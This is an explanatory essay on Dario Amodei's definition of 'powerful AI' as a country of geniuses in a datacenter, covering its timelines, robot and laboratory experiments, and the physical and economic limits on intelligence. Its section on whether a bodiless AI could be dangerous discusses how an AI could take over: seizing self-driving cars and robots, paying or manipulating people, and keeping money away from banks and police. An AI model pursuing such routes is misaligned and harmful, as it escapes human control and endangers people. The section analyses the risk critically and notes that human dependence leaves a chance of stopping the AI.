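# Dario Amodei's "powerful AI": a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and the physical world that limits it

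## What Amodei means by powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and has no body. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which he co-founded in 2021 after several years at OpenAI. According to the Hertz Foundation, which counts him among its fellows, he has a Princeton doctorate in biophysics, with a thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits. He also did postdoctoral work at Stanford, where he used mass spectrometry to study the proteins in cells and to look for signs of cancer. This training is relevant because the essay's boldest forecasts concern biology and neuroscience. On economic development, Amodei claims only to be an informed amateur.

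Anthropic had mostly talked about the risks of AI, and Amodei wrote the essay partly because people had concluded that he was a pessimist. It describes a world in which everything goes right, in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He had said fairly little about the benefits because he thought market forces would bring many of them anyway, whereas deliberate action could change the risks, and because an AI company that praises AI can sound like a propagandist. The essay's forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so the definition of powerful AI determines when that period begins, and any vagueness in the definition carries over into the forecasts.

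Amodei dislikes the more common term AGI, or artificial general intelligence. In a footnote he calls it imprecise and loaded with "sci-fi baggage and hype", and offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as an alternative. He is right that it is imprecise. People use AGI for anything from software that can do a competent office worker's job to a machine that outdoes every expert, so two people can agree that it is near while expecting different things. His complaint about science fiction is about tone. Amodei thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes serious claims seem unreal, and brings in unstated assumptions about what future people should want.

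A list of conditions is easier to argue about than a single contested word. But some of Amodei's conditions use imprecise phrases such as "most relevant fields", and he proposes no test for whether a system meets them. He also still sometimes uses the term "AGI". In his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he grouped AGI, powerful AI and the "country of geniuses" together in one sentence.

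### The six properties

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, though it might have a different design or consist of several models working together. He lists six properties it would have.

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. By intelligence Amodei means a general ability to solve problems, which takes in reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. Nobody alive is at that level in all of these fields, so the bar is above any single human even before speed and numbers come into it.

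2. It has every interface open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take them. Access alone is not enough, since Amodei requires more skill at these tasks than the most capable humans have.

3. It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, and come back with questions when it needs to.

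4. It has no physical body. It can, however, control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for itself.

5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or slow physical processes may hold it back.

6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (given extra training) for particular jobs.

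Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition almost word for word in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he turned from the benefits of such a system to its dangers.

### Speed and number of copies

A rough measurement supports the speed figure. In a footnote, Amodei notes that the AI systems of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. An adult who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read a 500-word page, so the model is about 60 times faster. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs twelve and a half minutes to write that page, so the model is about 38 times faster. If the page has 250 words and the model takes the same time, the ratios drop to 30 and 19. All four ratios fall inside Amodei's range. He adds that larger models tend to run slower and better chips tend to run them faster,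 and that so far the two effects have roughly cancelled out.

But typing is seldom the slow part of writing. A scientist may spend a day on one page of argument, and a model may produce many pages of intermediate reasoning before a one-page answer. The ratio for finished work could therefore be much higher or lower than the ratio for words.

The January 2026 essay gives inconsistent figures for speed. Amodei repeats the range of 10 to 100, but a little later he describes AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence he gives the imagined country ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Hundreds is above the range in the definition, and ten is at the bottom of it. A system that thinks hundreds of times faster might spend most of its time waiting for slower things, and so come out only ten times ahead, but Amodei does not make that argument. In *On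 The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, which is true of the definition but not quite true of the numbers. The range of 10 to 100 is safer to use.

The chips used to train a model can run many copies of it once training ends. Training takes a very large cluster of chips several months, while a single copy needs only a small part of that cluster to run. For a rough estimate of the number of copies, suppose that a cluster trains a model on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. By a standard rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the same cluster could generate about 10 million tokens a second. A copy that writes a page in 20 seconds generates about 33 tokens a second, so the cluster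 could run around 300,000 copies at that speed.

These inputs are rough assumptions, so the answer could be off by a factor of several. Still, it suggests that "millions" is reasonable for a somewhat larger cluster. Running each copy faster also means running fewer copies on the same chips. A cluster that can just manage a million copies at 10 times human speed could run only about 100,000 at 100 times.

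Running 50 million copies, the number in the January 2026 essay, would take about 160 times the capacity in this example. Amodei uses the number as a hypothetical rather than a forecast, asking the reader to "imagine, say, 50 million people" and to consider what a national security adviser should make of them. Press coverage was less tentative. In *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the essay for *Fortune* under a headline saying that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates.

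### The country analogy

The comparison with a country conveys scale and division of labour better than the image of a very clever chatbot does. One genius, however fast, works on only a few things at a time, whereas Amodei's country could work on software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft all at once.

Amodei concedes that the analogy to a country of geniuses is weaker on motives, because the geniuses could be anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to strange and alien in what they want. Human populations vary too, but within limits that other humans know from experience. An AI system's motives come from its training, which Amodei describes as more an art than a science. So even if every claim about the country's abilities is right, it is still an open question how the country would behave.

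Another problem, which Amodei does not discuss, is that the copies would lack variety. Fifty million people have had different teachers and lives, whereas copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, and are likely to share blind spots. If one copy misses an error in an experiment's design, a second may miss it too. Fine-tuning some groups for special tasks would help somewhat, but a million copies would still add labour more reliably than independent judgement. As Patel observed in the interview, the sameness also has advantages for an employer, because copies can pool what they know, and a firm that has vetted one can hire any number of others without the usual risk of a bad choice.

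Patel's main doubt was about learning on the job. His human video editors spend months picking up his tastes and those of his audience. He said language models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't coach them to improve over time as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a model can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that it learns from what it reads. He granted that this learning is a little weaker and shorter-lived than what a person learns in a job, but he thinks it may be enough. He pointed to programming, where few users complain that the model is new to the company. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code itself serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack.

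Patel has the stronger argument about the analogy. Without lasting learning, the population would be more like brilliant consultants in their first week than settled citizens. Amodei claims that such consultants would still transform the economy, which could be true, and he sees a good chance that developers will solve the learning problem within a year or two.

A real country also has land, factories and laboratories. This one has none of its own and must work through other people's.

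### When Amodei expects it

Amodei has given dates for powerful AI several times, from the 2024 essay to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). The last column shows the date each statement implies.

| Date | Amodei's statement | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2026 | Could be one to two years away, or considerably further | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
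| February 2026 | A 50/50 hunch of one to two years, maybe one to three; at least 90% within ten | Even odds by early 2028 or early 2029 |
| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

In twenty months, Amodei's earliest date moved from 2026 to about the middle of 2027, while his wording became firmer, from "could" to a conditional "likely". He told Patel that he had said 2026, maybe 2027, which is more definite than what he originally wrote. Anthropic's own forecast, as Patel quoted it, was late 2026 or early 2027.

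Amodei bases these dates on extrapolation from scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He thinks a few more years on the same curve would put AI ahead of people at essentially everything, though he allows that the curve might not continue. He also expects AI to speed up its own development by writing the code for its successors. In the interview, he estimated the gain from coding models at 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before.

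Amodei explained to Patel why he leaves a 10% chance that his ten-year forecast is wrong. About half of that is for upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories that make most advanced chips. The rest is for tasks whose results are hard to check. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. This second doubt matters because his definition of powerful AI includes writing superb novels and doing science beyond a Nobel laureate's level. Success at programming, where a computer can test the result, reduces the doubt only if the skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check. Amodei believes this is already happening.

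Patel also asked why, if the country of geniuses was so close, Anthropic was not buying every chip it could get. He said he would gladly pay for $5 trillion of computing power to run an actual country of geniuses, and he suspected that Amodei meant something less by the phrase. Amodei answered that customers may take years to adopt even a superb system, and that a company that commits to $1 trillion of computing a year and misjudges demand by one year goes bankrupt. This is a sound reason for caution even if the timeline is short, but it means that Anthropic's spending cannot count as evidence for a short timeline.

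By September 2026, Amodei was calling the exponential rate of AI development a "warning sign" and saying "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If the industry took that advice, powerful AI could arrive late even if the scaling laws held.

### How much of it exists in December 2026

In February, Amodei told Patel that the country of geniuses clearly did not exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did. Ten months later, AI systems have some of the six properties, but the definition requires all six.

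Existing models most clearly meet the speed criterion, since Amodei took his figure from systems already running in 2024. They have no bodies, and their copies routinely work on separate tasks. Developers also run them in teams, although it is harder to say whether a very large team would stay coordinated through months of work as a good human organisation does. The interfaces also exist, but it is less certain whether models use them better than the most capable humans. In February Amodei put the score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, at 65 to 70%, up from perhaps 15% 15 months earlier, and he named computer use as one of the obstacles to wider deployment. That score is now old and is best treated as a minimum.

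The strongest evidence on intelligence comes from mathematics and programming. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. By June, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. His examples of what powerful AI can do include proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software. But his definition covers most relevant fields, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof can be checked line by line. Novels can't be checked that way, and testing a biological hypothesis means waiting for the results of an experiment.

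Long independent work is the easiest property to quantify. In January Amodei cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do tasks that take a person about four hours with 50% reliability. That estimate is almost a year old and, like the OSWorld score, is a lower bound on what models can do in December.

Amodei's definition, however, includes tasks that take days or weeks, which the AI would carry out much as a smart employee would. An employee who finished only half of the four-hour assignments would need close supervision. Amodei also told Patel that writing 90% of the lines of code, as he said models already did at Anthropic, is well short of doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. He expected AI to handle coding from end to end within one or two years.

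## Acting on the physical world without a body

Powerful AI has no body, so it can act on the physical world only through machines or people. Amodei requires it to be more skilled than the most capable humans at anything a person can do over a computer link, including ordering materials and directing people. He writes that it "can control" robots and laboratory equipment, but doesn't say how well. It might also design robots, though his definition doesn't require this, and somebody would still have to make and assemble the parts.

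Amodei's definition is ambiguous about physical work that people already do from a distance, such as flying drones or operating surgical robots from a console. If this work counts as a remote operation, powerful AI has to do it better than the best humans. If it falls under the clause about robots, an AI that did it clumsily would still meet the definition. The second reading fits Amodei's examples of intelligence better, since those are theorems, novels and software. On either reading, the AI would also need money and permission to use other people's machines.

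### Knowledge, command and dexterity

Physical work takes three abilities that are easy to confuse. Knowledge means working out what should happen, command means getting a machine or a person to do it, and dexterity means making the movements well and correcting them from moment to moment. A retired surgeon whose hands shake has lost the dexterity but still has the knowledge and could direct a junior colleague. Similarly, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, treat the ability to execute an action as at least partly separate from the ability to decide which action to attempt.

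Amodei's definition guarantees that powerful AI has a lot of knowledge and a fair amount of command, but on the weaker reading it guarantees hardly any dexterity. How much that matters depends on the task.

In a cell-culture experiment, a scientist might grow living cells in dishes to see how they respond to a drug. A powerful AI could choose the cells, doses and controls, and interpret the microscope images as they came in. If software runs the laboratory's incubators, pipetting robots and microscopes, the AI could also direct most of the physical work. It would still need the cells, supplies, a sterile space and somebody to stock the machines and deal with spills and jams. In a laboratory without this automation, it would also need a technician to pipette by hand, and the quality of the data would depend partly on the technician's steadiness and care.

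An AI usually has no machine it can command to fix a leaking pipe under a kitchen sink. If a householder pointed a phone at the leak, the AI could probably identify the failed joint, order the part and explain the repair step by step. The householder would still have to find the shutoff valve, provide a wrench and do the physical work. Some important details are hard to convey by video, such as how much force a corroded nut will take before it shears. A professional plumber would be better at judging that, but would also have the least need for the AI's advice.

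An operating theatre may well contain a robot the AI could control, because surgeons already use robots whose instruments they move from a console. But the AI could not talk a novice through an operation as it could talk a householder through a repair, because tissue moves and bleeds, and a slip can do permanent harm in a second. Unless the AI had the dexterity to operate, a trained surgeon would have to do the cutting. The AI would also need an anaesthetist, nurses to position the patient and change the instruments, a hospital willing to take responsibility, and the patient's consent. Its diagnosis and planning might still help the surgeon a lot.

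### Physical skill in other definitions of AGI

Like Amodei's definition of powerful AI, most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill. In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier formulations and found that most concern non-physical tasks. They grade a system by how well it performs non-physical tasks and how wide a range of them it can do. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI.

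They also record some exceptions. Mark Gubrud, who used the term AGI in 1997, required that systems be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard for AGI at the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. They score a system out of 100% across ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision. They omit motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are the parts, such as motors, that produce movement). The theory of human abilities from which they took the ten areas does include such skills. According to an appendix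 in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard account of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor ones. The scoring still includes some motor skill, since one item measures how quickly and accurately the system moves a mouse pointer.

Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or robot among the abilities that a generally intelligent system should have, alongside writing, speech and computer use. They mention touch and smell as useful but do not develop them in detail.

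The forecasting site Metaculus has the most concrete physical test. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires, among other things, that a system be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions, or do something equivalent. The system must do this autonomously "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so it doesn't need its own body but must be able to use one. A system could do Nobel-level work in several sciences and still fail this condition.

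The best argument for requiring physical competence is that people use much of their intelligence to handle physical things. A cook in a strange kitchen finds the pans, judges the heat and rescues the sauce when it splits. A system that can only write out the recipe lacks these skills as well as hands. It may also lack knowledge, since Morris and colleagues allow that some cognitive tasks could turn out to require experience in a physical body.

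One argument against requiring physical ability is that a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. An exam that tests both thinking and gripping could fail a brilliant system because it has a poor gripper. A physical requirement would also deny the label to a system that could already do nearly all office and scientific desk work, even though such a system would change the world a good deal.

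The example of paralysis is a good reason not to require a body, but a weaker reason to ignore dexterity, because much of the skill of using a hand lies in the brain. Metaculus avoids this problem by assuming suitable hardware and testing whether the system can control it. Amodei can reasonably leave out both a body and dexterity, since he only needs a threshold from which to start counting years. But he then needs a separate argument to assume dexterity in his forecasts for the years after that threshold.

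### Project Fetch

AI systems have already acted on the physical world, on a small scale, through people and robots. In an experiment called Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office while people did the physical work. Then, in *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. None of them had much experience with robots. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet.

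In August 2025, the teams had one day to make the robot fetch a beach ball. They began with the manufacturer's hand controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its video camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

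The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online, discarded the easiest method and made no progress until the organisers gave it a hint. But that team was then faster at writing its steering program and working out how to plot the robot's position. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

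Safety also depended on people being physically present. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

The result is suggestive at best because the experiment compared only two teams on a single day. All eight participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have struggled more than people who had never relied on it. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the benefit.

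Ten months later, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the programming tasks three times without a human team. The table shows the time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed, and the total amount of code each wrote.

| | Time for four tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
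| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

In August 2025 Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck at the preliminary step of connecting to the robot. In the new test, the researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Anthropic had made no special effort to train its models for robotics, so the gain came from general improvement. The nineteenfold advantage over the people with Claude reflects both a better model and the absence of a human team, and it doesn't show how fast people would be with Opus 4.7.

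Claude still failed to fetch the ball because it lacked dexterity. It could steer the robot behind the ball and knock it towards home, but it controlled the ball poorly. People using a hand controller had succeeded after some practice, by noticing when the ball went off course and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

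Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely succeed with more time and more supporting software. That may be right, but the tasks left out the harder, low-level parts of robot control, such as developing a method for driving the robot's motors. So the experiment is strong evidence that a model can quickly take control of an unfamiliar machine, but much weaker evidence that it can move one skillfully.

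### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

In a larger experiment, described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 control of equipment in a robotic laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a fluorescent test protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, a method that uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

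GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients for plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus reference samples. A program checked that the robots could physically carry out the design. The robots combined the ingredients, incubated them and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

After six rounds over six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures.

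People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical wells gave very different results, Ginkgo's staff tested by hand which ingredient solutions were forming solids or dispensing badly, and the team changed several of them. The team also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Between the third and fourth rounds, they switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract.

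They also retested the most promising recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre. Smith and colleagues think differences in oxygen supply probably explain much of the gap between tubes and plates. The yield of some other recipes fell less in the plates, so the cheapest recipe in a tube was not the best for the robots.

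GPT-5 therefore can't be credited with the whole saving. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after the changes to the DNA and the extract, but in that round GPT-5 also gained internet access and a copy of the paper describing the previous record. A comparison with a published recipe also doesn't show what human scientists could have done with the same robots and the same number of plates.

A language model chose a laboratory's experiments for half a year while robots did most of the pipetting. OpenAI cautions that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators. Cell culture would be harder, because the cells have to stay alive and uncontaminated.

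### Whether a bodiless AI could be dangerous

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the best possible counterargument is its lack of a body. He replied that the AI could take control of existing robotic systems such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. In a footnote he added that it could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to do what it wanted. He also questioned whether effective control requires a physical presence, because people already do many things for someone they have never met.

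The strongest part of this reply is that an AI can get people to do physical work for it. Heads of government and crime bosses do little of their own physical work. A courier or contract laboratory that believes its client is an ordinary company has no special reason to refuse an order. So an AI without a body could still have a great deal of influence.

Taking over the world requires much more than influence, and Amodei's reply on this point rests on assumptions he doesn't defend. The AI would have to obtain money and keep it after banks or the police became suspicious. The people it hired would have to not know, or not care, what their work was for, even as the jobs grew larger and stranger. The AI would also have to take control of self-driving cars without their operators disconnecting them. Even then, it could use the cars to block roads and run people over, but not to repair a power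 station.

A new fleet of robots would, at first, have to come from factories that people own and staff. The AI would also depend on people for electricity and datacenter repairs until it had machines that could do this work. This dependence would give people some chance to stop the AI if they noticed in time and agreed on what to do.

However, an AI that people trusted might not have to seize anything. Engineers connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory because it was useful, and companies will have the same reason to connect later models to vehicles, factories and bank accounts. The more of these connections they build, the fewer of Amodei's assumptions have to hold for the danger to arise. An AI's lack of a body is most protective while its access is still limited and people can withdraw it quickly.

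### Physical jobs

Amodei has become less confident that human workers will be able to fall back on physical work. In October 2024, he thought humans were likely to keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". In January 2026, he considered the suggestion that people who lose office jobs could move into physical ones. He wrote that this might buy some time, but he was worried that it "won't buy much".

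His first reason was that machines already do a lot of physical labour, such as manufacturing, or soon will, such as driving. His second was that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. He added that even if AI displaced only cognitive work, the disruption would be larger and faster than any before it.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because neither gives a number of years. Five years could be a significant time in AI and still not be much for a 45-year-old accountant who retrains as an electrician. But the emphasis has clearly changed. Both essays define powerful AI the same way, including the clause about having no body, so the change must be in how soon Amodei expects capable robots to follow.

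The robot-dog experiments give him some support, since in under a year a general-purpose model went from failing to connect to a robot to programming most of its tasks alone. They are weaker evidence of how soon robots will have good hands at a price employers will pay. A company can start another copy of a model on chips it already has, but it has to build or buy every robot, maintain it and make it safe around people.

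Physical jobs will therefore probably be automated at different speeds. Driving and factory work are the most exposed, because the vehicle or production line already exists and mainly needs better control. Plumbing will probably take considerably longer, because plumbers work in a different building every day, on pipes that weren't installed with robots in mind.

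## What limits intelligence: experiments, data, people and physics

Even with plenty of robots and willing helpers, powerful AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and for officials to decide. Amodei uses such delays to argue against two extreme views of what powerful AI would do.

Amodei rejects two opposite views of what powerful AI would do. The first, often called the Singularity, is that superior intelligence would improve itself and then solve every scientific and practical problem almost at once, transforming the world in days or even seconds. Amodei objects that somebody still has to build hardware and run biological experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second view is that a lack of real-world data and the slowness of society already set the pace of progress, so minds better than ours would add very little. Amodei finds this equally implausible,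 because he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

These objections still allow a wide range of outcomes. An unavoidable delay could last a month or thirty years, and AI could drastically speed up work on hundreds of problems without speeding it up on thousands of others. Amodei accepts that the effect will vary by task and field, and he borrows an idea from economics to work out how.

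### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call inputs such as labour, land and capital "factors of production". The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has ten planes and six pilots, a seventh pilot puts another plane in the air. If it has ten pilots, an eleventh adds very little, however well he flies.

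Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. It helps enormously in pure mathematics, where thinking is nearly the whole job. It helps less in baking, where even a brilliant baker has to wait for the dough to rise. The closest economic research Amodei knows of concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the less visible investments in skills and organisation that make them productive.

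Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be smarter than people, faster, and available in millions of copies, and these qualities don't always go together. Checking a million X-rays takes many competent readers rather than one genius, but competent mathematicians may be unable to prove a hard theorem no matter how many of them work on it.

### The five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that could hold progress back once intelligence is plentiful. He calls the list a guess.

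The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and hardware, existing software and conversations with people add delays. Many experiments also have to run in sequence because each builds on the result of the last. A major project such as a cancer cure may therefore take a minimum amount of time that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

A lack of data also limits what intelligence can do. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Biologists lack data too. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* points out that even *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows, and that biologists can't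 predict how mutations in several genes will combine. *E. coli* has roughly 4,300 genes, so there are about 13 billion possible sets of three. No laboratory could test them all, so biologists need both better measurements and better theories.

Intrinsic complexity is harder to overcome, because some systems are chaotic. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity. Small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge gain in computing power or precision extends a forecast only slightly. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

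Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear has held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. He adds that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get round such obstacles.

Finally, physical laws limit what intelligence can do. Nothing travels faster than light, and some processes can't be reversed. Chips can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. In a discussion of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader calculated that a common AI chip used about ten million times that minimum. Engineers will probably run into problems with heat, cost and manufacturing long before they reach it.

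Amodei expects intelligence to work around several of these limits over time. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, which would reduce the delay. They could build instruments to collect the missing data. People could improve the clinical trial system, or set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Physical laws stay fixed, and he offers no way to predict a truly chaotic system.

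But the workarounds take time too. The Large Hadron Collider, the world's biggest particle accelerator, took about ten years to build, after years of planning and negotiation over money. A superintelligent physicist who needed a larger one might not get it within Amodei's five to ten years.

### What waiting does to a fast mind

Amodei gives no formula for the effect of such delays. The one below comes from computer engineering, where it is known as Amdahl's law, and the numbers are illustrations rather than his. Suppose that nothing can shorten a share *s* of a project's time, and that AI makes the rest go *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

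1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of waiting for experiments and seven years of thinking, writing and planning, so *s* is 0.3. An AI that works 100 times faster than people finishes the seven years' work in less than four weeks. The project still takes just over three years, because the waiting hasn't changed. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than about 3.3 times faster.

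| Share of time that nothing can shorten | Speed-up at *k* = 10 | Speed-up at *k* = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

For a project to run ten times faster, unavoidable waiting can take up at most about 9% of the original time at *k* = 100, and none of it at *k* = 10.

A six-week cell culture would last about 11.5 subjective years for an AI running 100 times faster than a human mind. The AI could use that time to reanalyse every earlier result and plan for every likely outcome, but it couldn't find out which outcome had occurred until the culture was finished.

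The formula assumes that the AI needs as many experiments as a human team would. Amodei notes that the AI might choose experiments better and learn more from each. If careful planning cut a project from ten rounds of cell culture to four, the waiting would fall from 60 weeks to 24. In a project that is mostly waiting, this would save far more time than thinking faster.

### Latency and throughput

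Latency is the time one experiment or project takes. Throughput is the number a field completes in a year. A project that needs five six-week cultures in a row has a latency of at least 30 weeks. If a hundred laboratories each run such a project, the field gets a hundred results in the same time instead of one, but no result arrives sooner.

Amodei describes an unavoidable delay combined with "massive parallelism". The GPT-5 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks are a small example. The six rounds took about a month each on average, but a typical round tested thousands of mixtures.

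Parallel work can also shorten a single project. A team that tries 32 candidate molecules one at a time, at six weeks each, could need nearly four years to find the one that works. If it tests all 32 at once, it needs six weeks. This isn't possible when the team needs the result of each test to choose the next candidate.

Parallel experiments also need incubators, reagents and technicians, and each extra laboratory bench costs money and takes time to install. So unless existing laboratories had a lot of spare capacity, a country of geniuses would increase the number of experiments only as fast as laboratories expanded.

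### Weak links in economic models

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth won't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

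Jones's example is a stronger objection to today's AI than to the powerful AI Amodei describes. Choosing a hypothesis is an intellectual task, and powerful AI would by definition do it better than a Nobel laureate. The remaining links would be things intelligence alone can't replace, such as laboratory space, electricity and legal permission.

How much a scarce input limits output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with σ between 0 and 1, if inputs with a share *s* of the total weight stay fixed while all the others become unlimited, output can rise by a factor of at most *s* to the power −σ/(1 − σ). With *s* at 0.3 and σ at 0.5, the limit is 3.3, the same as in the speed-up formula. With the same *s*, there is almost no gain when σ is close to 0, but output could rise more than 120-fold when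 σ is 0.8. People who agree about which inputs are scarce can therefore still expect very different amounts of growth if they assume different values of σ.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide the work of key sectors of the American economy into tasks and estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They find that capital, which includes machines, has improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than labour. Automation therefore contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

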